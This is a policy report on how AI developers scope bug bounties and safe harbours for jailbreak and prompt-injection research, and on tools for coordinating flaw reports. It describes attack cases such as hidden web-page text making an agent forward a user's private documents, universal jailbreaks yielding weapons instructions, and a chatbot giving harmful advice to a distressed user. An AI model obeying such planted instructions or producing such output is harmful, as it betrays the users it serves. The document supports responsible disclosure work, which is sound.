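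The ten questions provide the specification that an ordinary chatbot lacks, because anyone who knows them can check whether a prompt has succeeded. So the first premise can hold even for jailbreaks if a developer writes a test. But such a test covers only one subject, and only people admitted to the programme can use it to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that participants must also sign a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts and findings.

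Google's October 2025 rules excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" (roughly, cases where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend). SecurityWeek reports that Google does accept other attacks, including those that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without approval, or extract a model's parameters. The top reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product. A prompt injection that does this would seem to qualify because of its effect, even though Google explicitly excludes prompt injections.

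Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply. Its *Model safety bug bounty program* covers jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguard classifiers for its Claude models. The company uses an internal rubric to score the extracted answers for detail and accuracy. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier campaign in which researchers attacked classifiers that the company had not yet released to the public. That campaign was closer to invited pre-release testing than to disclosure by outsiders.

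Since the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic has also run an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this channel but point out that Anthropic has no equivalent for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks.

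Microsoft publishes a separate table of severity ratings for common types of vulnerability in AI systems. Piao and colleagues quote one entry as describing manipulated inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". Read literally, that would exclude an input that works only some of the time. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues reported that Microsoft's bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users, so Microsoft, like Google, was judging prompt injections by whom they affected.

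### A survey of 264 companies

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, checked whether these developers are typical. They took 264 AI companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists and looked for their disclosure policies on company websites, bounty platforms and search engines, finding 168 policies or contact pages. They then sorted 422 passages from the 48 companies that mentioned AI problems by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages to check that they agreed. The team also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to the AI rules between 2018 and August 2025.

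The search found no reporting channel for 36% of the companies. 40% ran a bounty, and the rest had a disclosure policy without rewards or just a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI problems, though 48% of the companies that build models did. The table shows how many policies accept or exclude some of the main types of AI problem.

| Type of problem | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
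| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept a problem described as a security breach, but often refuse one described in terms of the model's output. The numbers are small, and the categories overlap, since a prompt injection can also expose another person's data. Even so, the numbers suggest that the large developers are typical of the industry in excluding jailbreaks.

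The companies' reasons match the difficulties with defining a reportable flaw. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said a direct fix was impossible.

A company whose rules don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent about AI. One of them, Cursor, makes a coding assistant and has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The researchers classed 46 other companies as actively clarifying their rules and 103 as restrictive, but 96 of the restrictive companies simply had no reporting channel. The study did not cover the rules of private programmes, which the researchers could not see, and its data predate OpenAI's 2026 bounty. When the data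 were collected, OpenAI sent reports about model behaviour to a separate form with no reward.

They also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it probably over-represents harms that are easy to see. Even so, the gap is so wide that the companies' definitions seem to leave out much of what goes wrong in public.

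### How often a behaviour has to recur

OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Google's experience shows why some rule is needed. Its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video, and they couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

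If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it is absent from all *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
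| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

A threshold of one in two makes triage quick. If an analyst tries the prompt ten times and never sees the reported behaviour, she can close the report with little risk of error. For a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts, she would need about 300 failed attempts to be 95% sure that she hadn't just been unlucky.

But the success-rate threshold is a poor measure of danger. Someone seeking weapons instructions can keep repeating a prompt that works one time in ten, and it will almost certainly work at least once in 50 attempts. In a hijacking, the attacker doesn't need to repeat anything. If 1,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work one time in ten, about 100 of them will follow the instructions, yet OpenAI's published rule would exclude that attack.

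The formula overstates the risk if the developer notices the repeated attempts. If OpenAI suspends a user's account after five tries, a jailbreak that works 10% of the time has had only a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true. Google notes that closely related models may respond differently, and that changes in tuning or in the system instructions can make a problem disappear and come back. If the analyst's copy of the model differs from the researcher's in some way that matters, the analyst may have no chance of reproducing the problem, even with 300 more attempts.

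A useful report would give the number of successes and attempts, the model version, the date and the full conversation. Even then, a result near the threshold is open to argument. For example, 27 successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 54%, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Cattell and colleagues suggest that developers build a system that automatically reruns the submitted samples, both to verify a report and to catch the problem if it returns in a later version. That would make low rates much easier to check than having an analyst type prompts by hand.

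### Four sample reports

Suppose a user persuades a general-purpose chatbot to insult him. OpenAI lists this as an example of what it does not want reported, and it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed. The same words could be a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition if they came from a homework helper described in its model card as suitable for children.

A universal jailbreak that produces weapons instructions is a flaw on the broad definition, because the developer forbids the output. It isn't clearly a vulnerability, since nobody has stolen data or broken into a system. OpenAI and Anthropic would each consider a report of it from a researcher admitted to the right private programme. Google would exclude it from its reward programme. A narrow scope is hardest to defend in this case, because the potential harm is far greater than that of many bugs Google pays for.

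*A chatbot gives harmful advice to a distressed user.* The victim is the user in the session, so Google's point that jailbreaks affect only a user's own session does not reassure here. If the user acts on the advice and is hurt, that is an incident. A researcher who gets the same advice while posing as such a user has found a flaw, but she may have trouble reporting it. The reply may appear only after a long conversation and only in some runs. OpenAI might accept it as a direct path to user harm, but if the only remedy is to retrain the model, it could reject the report because it lacks a discrete fix.

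If hidden text on a web page makes a user's agent send her private documents to a stranger, that is an ordinary breach of confidentiality, with an attacker, a victim and a result that an analyst can check. OpenAI accepts reports of such an attack if it works at least half the time. Google excludes prompt injection but accepts leaks of sensitive data, so a researcher reporting to Google would do better to lead with the stolen documents than with the prompt injection.

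## What a safe harbour protects a researcher from

Suppose a researcher pays for an ordinary chatbot account and types 200 prompts that disguise requests for weapons instructions in various ways. One works, and she reports it to the developer. She has not guessed a password or seen anyone else's data, but the developer could still close her account or sue her for breaking its terms of service. It could also try to sue her under computer-misuse law or a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, and a prosecutor could in principle charge her under either. The developer can promise not to close her account or sue her, but it does not control whether a prosecutor charges her.

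### Computer-misuse law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use it against someone who accessed a model in an unintended way, though they accept that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

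The researcher had permission to use the chatbot, so the developer would have to argue that this permission did not cover jailbreaks, which its terms banned. The US Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use at work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, despite his improper purpose, because the database was open to him. The court left undecided whether a written policy alone can close off part of a computer.

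By that reasoning, getting a chatbot to give a prohibited answer looks like misuse of permitted access, while getting it to reveal another customer's conversation looks more like entering a closed area. A developer might argue that its safeguard classifiers are also a barrier to access, and it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

In early 2024, while defending itself against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT, done by prompting it, amounted to hacking. The allegation is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue a researcher, because it was made against a large company that had sued OpenAI first, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

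The US Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in 2022, when it announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

The policy guides federal prosecutors, so it does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only security flaws. A researcher who makes a chatbot leak private files is clearly testing security, but one who shows that it gives dangerous medical advice may not be. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend the definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy prohibits. The department had not done so by early 2026. CyberScoop reported then that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties,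 was trying to get businesses to offer AI researchers similar protection themselves.

### The copyright rule on digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A company can sue over a violation. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can also be a crime.

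To apply this rule to a jailbreak, a developer would argue that its software is a copyrighted work, that its safeguards control access to the work, and that the prompt bypassed them. The second claim is weak because the researcher already has access to the chatbot through her account. A classifier that blocks weapons instructions controls which answers she gets, and it isn't obviously protecting anyone's copyright.

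Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular activities from section 1201 on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the cycle that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including tests for bias. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that HackerOne, academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, supported the petition. The Office refused the exemption, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

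Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, acknowledged that the research was important but recommended refusing an exemption. The researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from copyright law, so in her view an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns" (Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*).

Her reasoning helps researchers in one respect. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that the usual techniques of AI trustworthiness research do not violate section 1201, and it believes the final rule did so, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. The council campaigned for that outcome, so it has reason to read the rule generously. Even on its reading, researchers got an official explanation but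 no exemption. A developer could still sue, and the researcher would have to pay a lawyer to present the explanation to a judge.

A new cycle opened on 9 June 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on 28 October that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research on computer programs among the renewals, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030. Like the Justice Department's policy, it covers only security research.

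The Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It is unclear whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, and a new exemption would not take effect until October 2027.

### Breach of terms of service

A developer can act against a jailbreak without calling it hacking. Customers accept the terms of service when they open an account, so breaking those terms is a breach of contract. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection all prohibited many of the activities involved in jailbreak research. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing.

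The Justice Department's policy and the copyright exemptions don't alter a private contract. Unless a legislature intervenes, only the developer can waive its terms. It might struggle to show that a privately reported jailbreak had cost it much money, so large damages seem unlikely. The threat of a suit could still deter a student who can't afford a lawyer.

Some terms concern findings that would embarrass a company or cost it money without endangering the public. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, added a warning that if users knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The licence for Meta's Llama 2 model ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. Longpre and colleagues see such clauses as a way to deter research into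 whether models copy protected work.

### Account suspension

A developer can suspend an account without going to court or giving a reason. The researcher may then lose access to the model for all her other work, including work that broke no rules.

Longpre and colleagues knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who reported with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gives no refunds, so replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new ones.

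Southen also co-authored the paper, and he was testing an image generator. So the public evidence of suspensions by language-model developers is mostly cases outsiders can't check.

The same paper compared how seven companies enforced their usage policies in early 2024.

| Company | Gave users some justification | Had an appeal process | Suspensions known to Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
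| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None found | None reported |
| Anthropic | No | None found | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | None found | None reported |
| Midjourney | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | None found | None reported |

A company with no known suspensions was not necessarily more tolerant. Researchers could download Meta's Llama models, for example, and test them on their own machines, so Meta had no account to suspend.

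Downloading a model avoids the account problem but changes what the researcher is testing. A model on her own computer runs without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, so a jailbreak that works there may fail against the deployed product. Many of the most widely used models can't be downloaded.

### How much research these risks prevent

The evidence that these risks deter research is plausible but thin. Longpre and colleagues based their account on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They reported that some researchers:

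- delay or narrow a project until they have seen what happens to others who try something similar;
- test milder attacks, for example by studying text instead of images or tools;
- share findings only with close contacts, or publish them late.

They acknowledge that their sample of people who chose to do safety research is skewed, because it leaves out anyone the legal risk had put off completely. That omission could hide a large effect. But the people in the sample were also campaigning for protection, and the paper gives no figure for how many projects were dropped or changed.

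A few months later, in the policy memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused AI companies of "implicitly threatening to ban" researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. All three had worked on the earlier paper, so the memo is not independent confirmation.

Plenty of jailbreak research has gone ahead despite the risks. Longpre and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies that attacked released models, using methods that ranged from rare languages to persuasion, and say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Much of the work focused on OpenAI's models and on Llama. Researchers may have chosen Llama because they feared suspension, or because a downloaded model costs little to query and does not change during an experiment.

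Evidence from neighbouring fields is consistent with the informal reports. Most of the security researchers in the government's 2016 survey worried about legal action. Social media platforms have suspended researchers' accounts and sent them legal threats, and Ars Technica reported in 2023 that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from Elon Musk. AI researchers probably share this worry, but this evidence doesn't show how much research it has prevented.

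### What the 2024 proposal would have companies promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted two commitments for developers to adopt, and the organisers also published an open letter calling for them. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise researchers who follow its disclosure policy that it will:

- make no claim against them under section 1201;
- treat their research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws;
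- waive any terms of service that would prohibit the research, for that purpose only;
- make it known that they acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action.

These promises cover the developer's own lawsuits. The last one resembles a promise in CISA's template for federal agencies. It commits the developer only to speak up, since a company can't prevent another company or a prosecutor from taking legal action.

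The account safe harbour is worded more cautiously. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it penalised wrongly. It would also offer an appeal, respond promptly to research proposals with the help of independent reviewers, and not restrict a project merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. These conditions come from software security, but the proposal applies them to every kind of output a usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation.

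### What companies promise now

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording left some doubt about what it covered. At the time, other developers' safe harbours applied only to traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

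Those policies are more than two years old, and some have probably changed. Researchers can now send certain findings to newer channels, such as Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. But a company can accept a report without promising not to sue or suspend the person who sends it, so researchers still have to check each programme's terms to see whether their accounts are safe while testing.

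Some companies still use security-only wording. OpenAI's security page invites hackers acting in good faith to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". IBM's safe harbour (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition and covers only people testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability". If someone found that an IBM model gave racist advice, their protection would depend on whether IBM regarded this as a security flaw.

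HackerOne (2026) tried to fill that gap on 20 January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company can adopt. Companies that adopt it authorise researchers to test their AI systems in good faith and give them legal protection for doing so. CyberScoop reports that the framework is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour that could affect security. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor for ordinary software, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 and describes as widely adopted.

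Standard safe-harbour wording saves a researcher from interpreting a different policy for every company, but it protects her only at companies that have adopted it. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model is often worth testing on another's, but she needs the second developer's permission too. Legal authorisation also doesn't necessarily prevent an automated system from restricting or suspending her account.

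HackerOne wants companies to adopt its safe-harbour terms, and it also sells bounty and testing services to those companies. This gives it a reason to draft terms they will accept, which may help adoption but could also leave researchers with less protection than they asked for.

### Telling researchers from misusers

The main objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught seeking weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. The developer can't tell what the person intends to do with the answer.

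Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people do, and that anyone who claims it should have to justify their conduct afterwards. They take the idea from a proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on social media. Someone who extracts a recipe from a model and never reports it, or who reports it but also sells it, has broken the rules and gets no protection. The developer loses nothing by promising a safe harbour in these cases, because the person can still be sued or prosecuted just as before.

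This reply works well for lawsuits, which always come after the event, but less well for account suspensions. Suspension is one of the developer's safeguards because it limits how many times a person can try to get a dangerous answer. If a prompt obtains one on 2% of independent attempts, someone whose account is closed after five attempts has about a 10% chance of success, while someone allowed 100 attempts has about an 87% chance. If the second person turns out to have lied about being a researcher, closing the account afterwards does not remove any dangerous answer they already have.

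The developer could instead check researchers before exempting them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that it delegate these checks to universities, non-profit organisations or a public body such as the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, approve its own researchers, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social-media data.

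Independent vetting would stop a developer from admitting only sympathetic researchers, unless the developer chose the vetting bodies with the same aim. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a company might accept very few partners or leave out the more critical ones. People without an institution would also find it harder to be admitted. Southen, for example, was an independent artist, and it is not obvious who would have vouched for him.

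A developer that doesn't want to share control over access could keep suspending suspicious accounts and offer a prompt appeal that restores access only to researchers who followed the rules. This is close to CISA's advice to agencies to defend first and check for a researcher's report later. Researchers would lose some time while they appealed, but the developer would keep all its protection against misuse. The approach would work only if appeals took days, not months, and someone with authority to restore accounts read them.

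The federal directive forbids agencies from limiting testing to vetted people, on the grounds that attackers can reach a public website anyway. The same reasoning supports offering the legal safe harbour to everyone who tests a public chatbot, since misusers can also open accounts and the safe harbour protects only people who behave well. It does not support exempting everyone from suspension, because an exempt user can continue activity that would get an ordinary attacker suspended. There is therefore a good case for vetting people before granting them an exemption.

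### Who decides what good faith means

A promise that depends on good conduct gives a researcher little protection if the developer can decide, for any reason, that her conduct was bad. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company should not have sole discretion over that judgment. Under their proposal, a researcher could justify her actions in court if the company broke its promise. Federal agencies judge good faith themselves, but their policies must include the directive's minimum protections, whereas an AI developer can set its own terms.

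HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the guidance for its security framework, does not count research done for extortion as good faith. It advises researchers who are unsure whether a test is acceptable to ask before they run it, where possible. If the company and the researcher disagree, it directs them to common security research practice.

That last rule is useful for software because the field has developed common practice over decades. Most security researchers would agree that one leaked file proves the flaw in a web server and that copying the whole folder would be excessive. Longpre and colleagues found no comparable agreement in AI research, where people differed on which forms of red teaming were acceptable, whether to warn the company before publishing, and whether to release the prompts.

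The researcher in the opening example typed 200 prompts. A developer might think 20 would have been enough, and the researcher might reply that a success rate measured on 20 attempts is too uncertain to be useful. No established norm settles this disagreement, so a disclosure policy for language models should state how many attempts it permits, which topics need advance approval, and how much of a dangerous answer a researcher may extract.

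### When the output itself is a crime

A software researcher can usually prove a flaw by exploiting it once and then stopping, but a single successful test of whether a model will generate child sexual abuse material may already be an offence. Possessing such images is a crime in the US and many other countries. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content can be illegal even for red teaming, particularly with models that generate images or video.

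A developer can't waive the criminal law, so no company's safe harbour would protect a researcher from prosecution. The Justice Department's 2022 policy concerns charges under the computer-misuse statute, so it wouldn't protect a researcher charged under a different law. Longpre and colleagues ask governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, a government safe harbour. A prosecutor's statement of policy could provide one quickly, but they think a guarantee might require legislation.

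Until then, an outside researcher could show that her technique gets past the filter for a type of image that is lawful but that the developer prohibits, and warn the developer that it may also work on illegal images. This is weaker evidence than a direct test. The developer could dismiss the report by saying that a separate filter blocks illegal images, and she would have no lawful way to check.

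### When an agent reaches someone else's system

A developer can authorise tests of its own model, but not of every website the model might visit. To find out whether an AI agent follows hidden instructions, a researcher can put them on her own web page and let the agent read a mailbox she created for the purpose. The test then uses only systems that belong to her or to the developer that authorised it.

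If a researcher asks a developer's AI agent to find a way into a real shop's customer database, the shop could still complain to the police or sue her, whatever the developer has promised, because it has not authorised the test. The developer could confirm that she was testing its agent in good faith, but the shop might reasonably answer that nobody had asked its permission. A federal agency's promise likewise does not bind a supplier whose system is tested.

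Accidents are harder to assess because an agent chooses some of its own steps. A test that the researcher confined to her own page might still lead the agent to open a stranger's site. Her best protection is to block the agent's access to everything outside the test before she starts, and to stop and report at once if it reaches something outside anyway. If the developer's product doesn't let her restrict the agent, a realistic test may need a copy of the service that the developer has cut off from the internet.

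### When the answer is dangerous to keep or publish

Disclosure policies usually assume that secrecy can end, because publishing an exploit does much less harm once the vendor has patched the bug and customers have installed the patch. But a working weapons recipe remains dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it. The usual 90 days of confidentiality is therefore suitable at most for the jailbreak method, and the model's output may never be safe to publish.

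The draft terms from Longpre and colleagues deal with part of this problem by requiring a researcher to keep details confidential for as long as releasing them would break the law, but some dangerous information is legal to publish. A researcher who published it could also fail to meet the Justice Department's condition that she try to avoid harm to the public. She could instead use the limited disclosure that CERT/CC describes, and publish the type of attack, the model version and the success rate while withholding the prompt and the model's answer.

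The developer needs to see the model's answer to judge how serious the flaw is, and the researcher needs a record in case the developer later disputes what she reported. A policy could ask her to send the full text through an encrypted channel, get a receipt, and then delete her copy. The receipt would have to describe what she submitted in enough detail to support an appeal if the developer suspended her account.

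## Who receives, ranks and passes on reports

Suppose the researcher with 200 prompts reports her working jailbreak to the developer, then finds that it also works on a rival company's chatbot. The first developer has no general duty to warn the second, and both may be unaware of some businesses that have built products on their models. If the jailbreak were a software bug, a coordinator could take over. Several bodies accept reports about AI systems, but they ask for different information, and many don't pass on what they receive.

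### Why one report can concern many companies

Some jailbreaks transfer, meaning they work on models from different developers. This is separate from whether a jailbreak is universal, since a universal jailbreak may work on only one model. Longpre and Appel argue that a flaw in one system is often present in similar systems, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. If she publishes as soon as that developer has fixed the problem, attackers can use her method on the other systems.

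Not every jailbreak that works on one model works on others. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, so withstanding one test doesn't guarantee that a model is secure. FAR.AI measured the cost of breaking each model, not whether one prompt broke several. But developers clearly protect their models unevenly, so somebody has to find out which models a given jailbreak affects.

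Users can also reach a single model by many routes. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own website, programming interface and coding tool, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other businesses build models into their products, often without the public knowing.

If hidden text can trick an email assistant into forwarding a user's inbox, the model's developer could train the model to ignore such text, and the company selling the assistant could make it ask the user before sending anything. Both need the report, and so do companies selling similar assistants. The researcher is unlikely to be able to identify all of them herself.

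### The proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed three remedies in *Position*. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. Better infrastructure would send each report to everyone affected.

The standard report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also lists the policies the behaviour breaks and includes tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns the model's output, the researcher should say how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, to help an analyst decide how many times to try a prompt before giving up.

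The infrastructure would include a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel say the Center would pass reports to data providers, developers, the sites that host models, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to wait before publication and handle requests for more time. Software coordinators do much the same, but the Center would also cover flaws that are not security vulnerabilities.

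The paper argues for a policy, and nobody has yet tested the Center. The paper's 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where CERT/CC is based. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. An employee's name on a paper doesn't commit the employer, so the author list is better evidence of specialists' interest than of developers' willingness to take part.

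### What researchers find when they try to report

Longpre was also one of four lead authors on *FLARE-AI*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The table shows eight of the 12 systems.

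| Reporting system | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty form | Its own | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content report form | Its own | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, HackerOne form | Its own | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI reward programme | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
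| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS form has more than seven times as many fields as OpenAI's bounty form.

Three of the eight systems that coordinate belong to developers, yet the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A "yes" in the last column may therefore overstate how widely a report is shared. A researcher who wants everyone to know usually has to enter much the same information on several forms.

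Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or did not know which one applied to the flaw they had found. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. According to the team, this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media.

The forms also leave out details that recipients need. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and where the researcher was, since laws vary by place. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text. Coordinators want to know whether the reporter has published or is about to, because that changes how fast they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question.

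### One report's route through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is the team's attempt at a single form. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine who worked for AI developers and four from coordinating bodies. Researchers wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail for triage. The team compromised by requiring only six fields, offering up to 30, and hiding those that don't apply.

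The researcher with the jailbreak would begin with three yes-or-no questions:

1. *Has the flaw already caused harm?* She answers no, so the form does not treat it as an incident.
2. *Could someone with bad intent use it?* She answers yes, and the form adds questions about how an attacker might do so.
3. *Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?* She answers no. Had she said yes, the form would have told her where to report such material and stopped her from submitting it, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

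She then selects both chatbots as affected systems, and the form links to the policies that the behaviour may breach. She describes the jailbreak and explains how to reproduce it. The software turns her answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests where to send it. The suggested recipients would include both developers and could also include CERT/CC and a public database.

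A researcher can download her report from FLARE-AI and send it herself, or let the service deliver it to the recipients she chooses. By default, the service keeps no copy and doesn't ask who she is. One submission can therefore replace many separate forms without giving a new institution control over the report.

Recipients don't have to act on a report, so a researcher could reach six companies in one step and hear nothing from any of them. FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of flaw, but each recipient applies its own rules, and most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Some reports go to an official email address, and when Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's, he got only an automated reply.

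The FLARE-AI team has not shown that the service increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. They tested early prototypes by asking security researchers to report flaws they had already found. This revealed ambiguous terms and a missing "unknown" option, which the team fixed. They left the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. The people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, although the service is meant to reach developers everywhere.

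### What coordinators and developers pass on now

FLARE-AI can send a report directly into CERT/CC's existing process, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues wanted when they opposed separate institutions for AI. In 2024, CERT/CC staff published a report on what they had learned from AI cases. The *FLARE-AI* team cite it as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but say that people reporting AI flaws still use coordinators too little.

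CERT/CC's researchers have also designed Vultron, a formal procedure for cases with many vendors. It tracks each case as a set of states, such as whether each vendor knows about the flaw and has a fix ready, so everyone can see who is holding up publication. The same procedure could track several AI developers if they agree on what counts as a fix.

Researchers can use CERT/CC's form to report vulnerabilities in any company's system, but not other kinds of problems. A flaw that lets someone hijack an email assistant plainly qualifies. Many jailbreaks do not clearly fit the definition of a vulnerability, so a researcher could not be sure that CERT/CC would take on a jailbreak, even if it affected several vendors.

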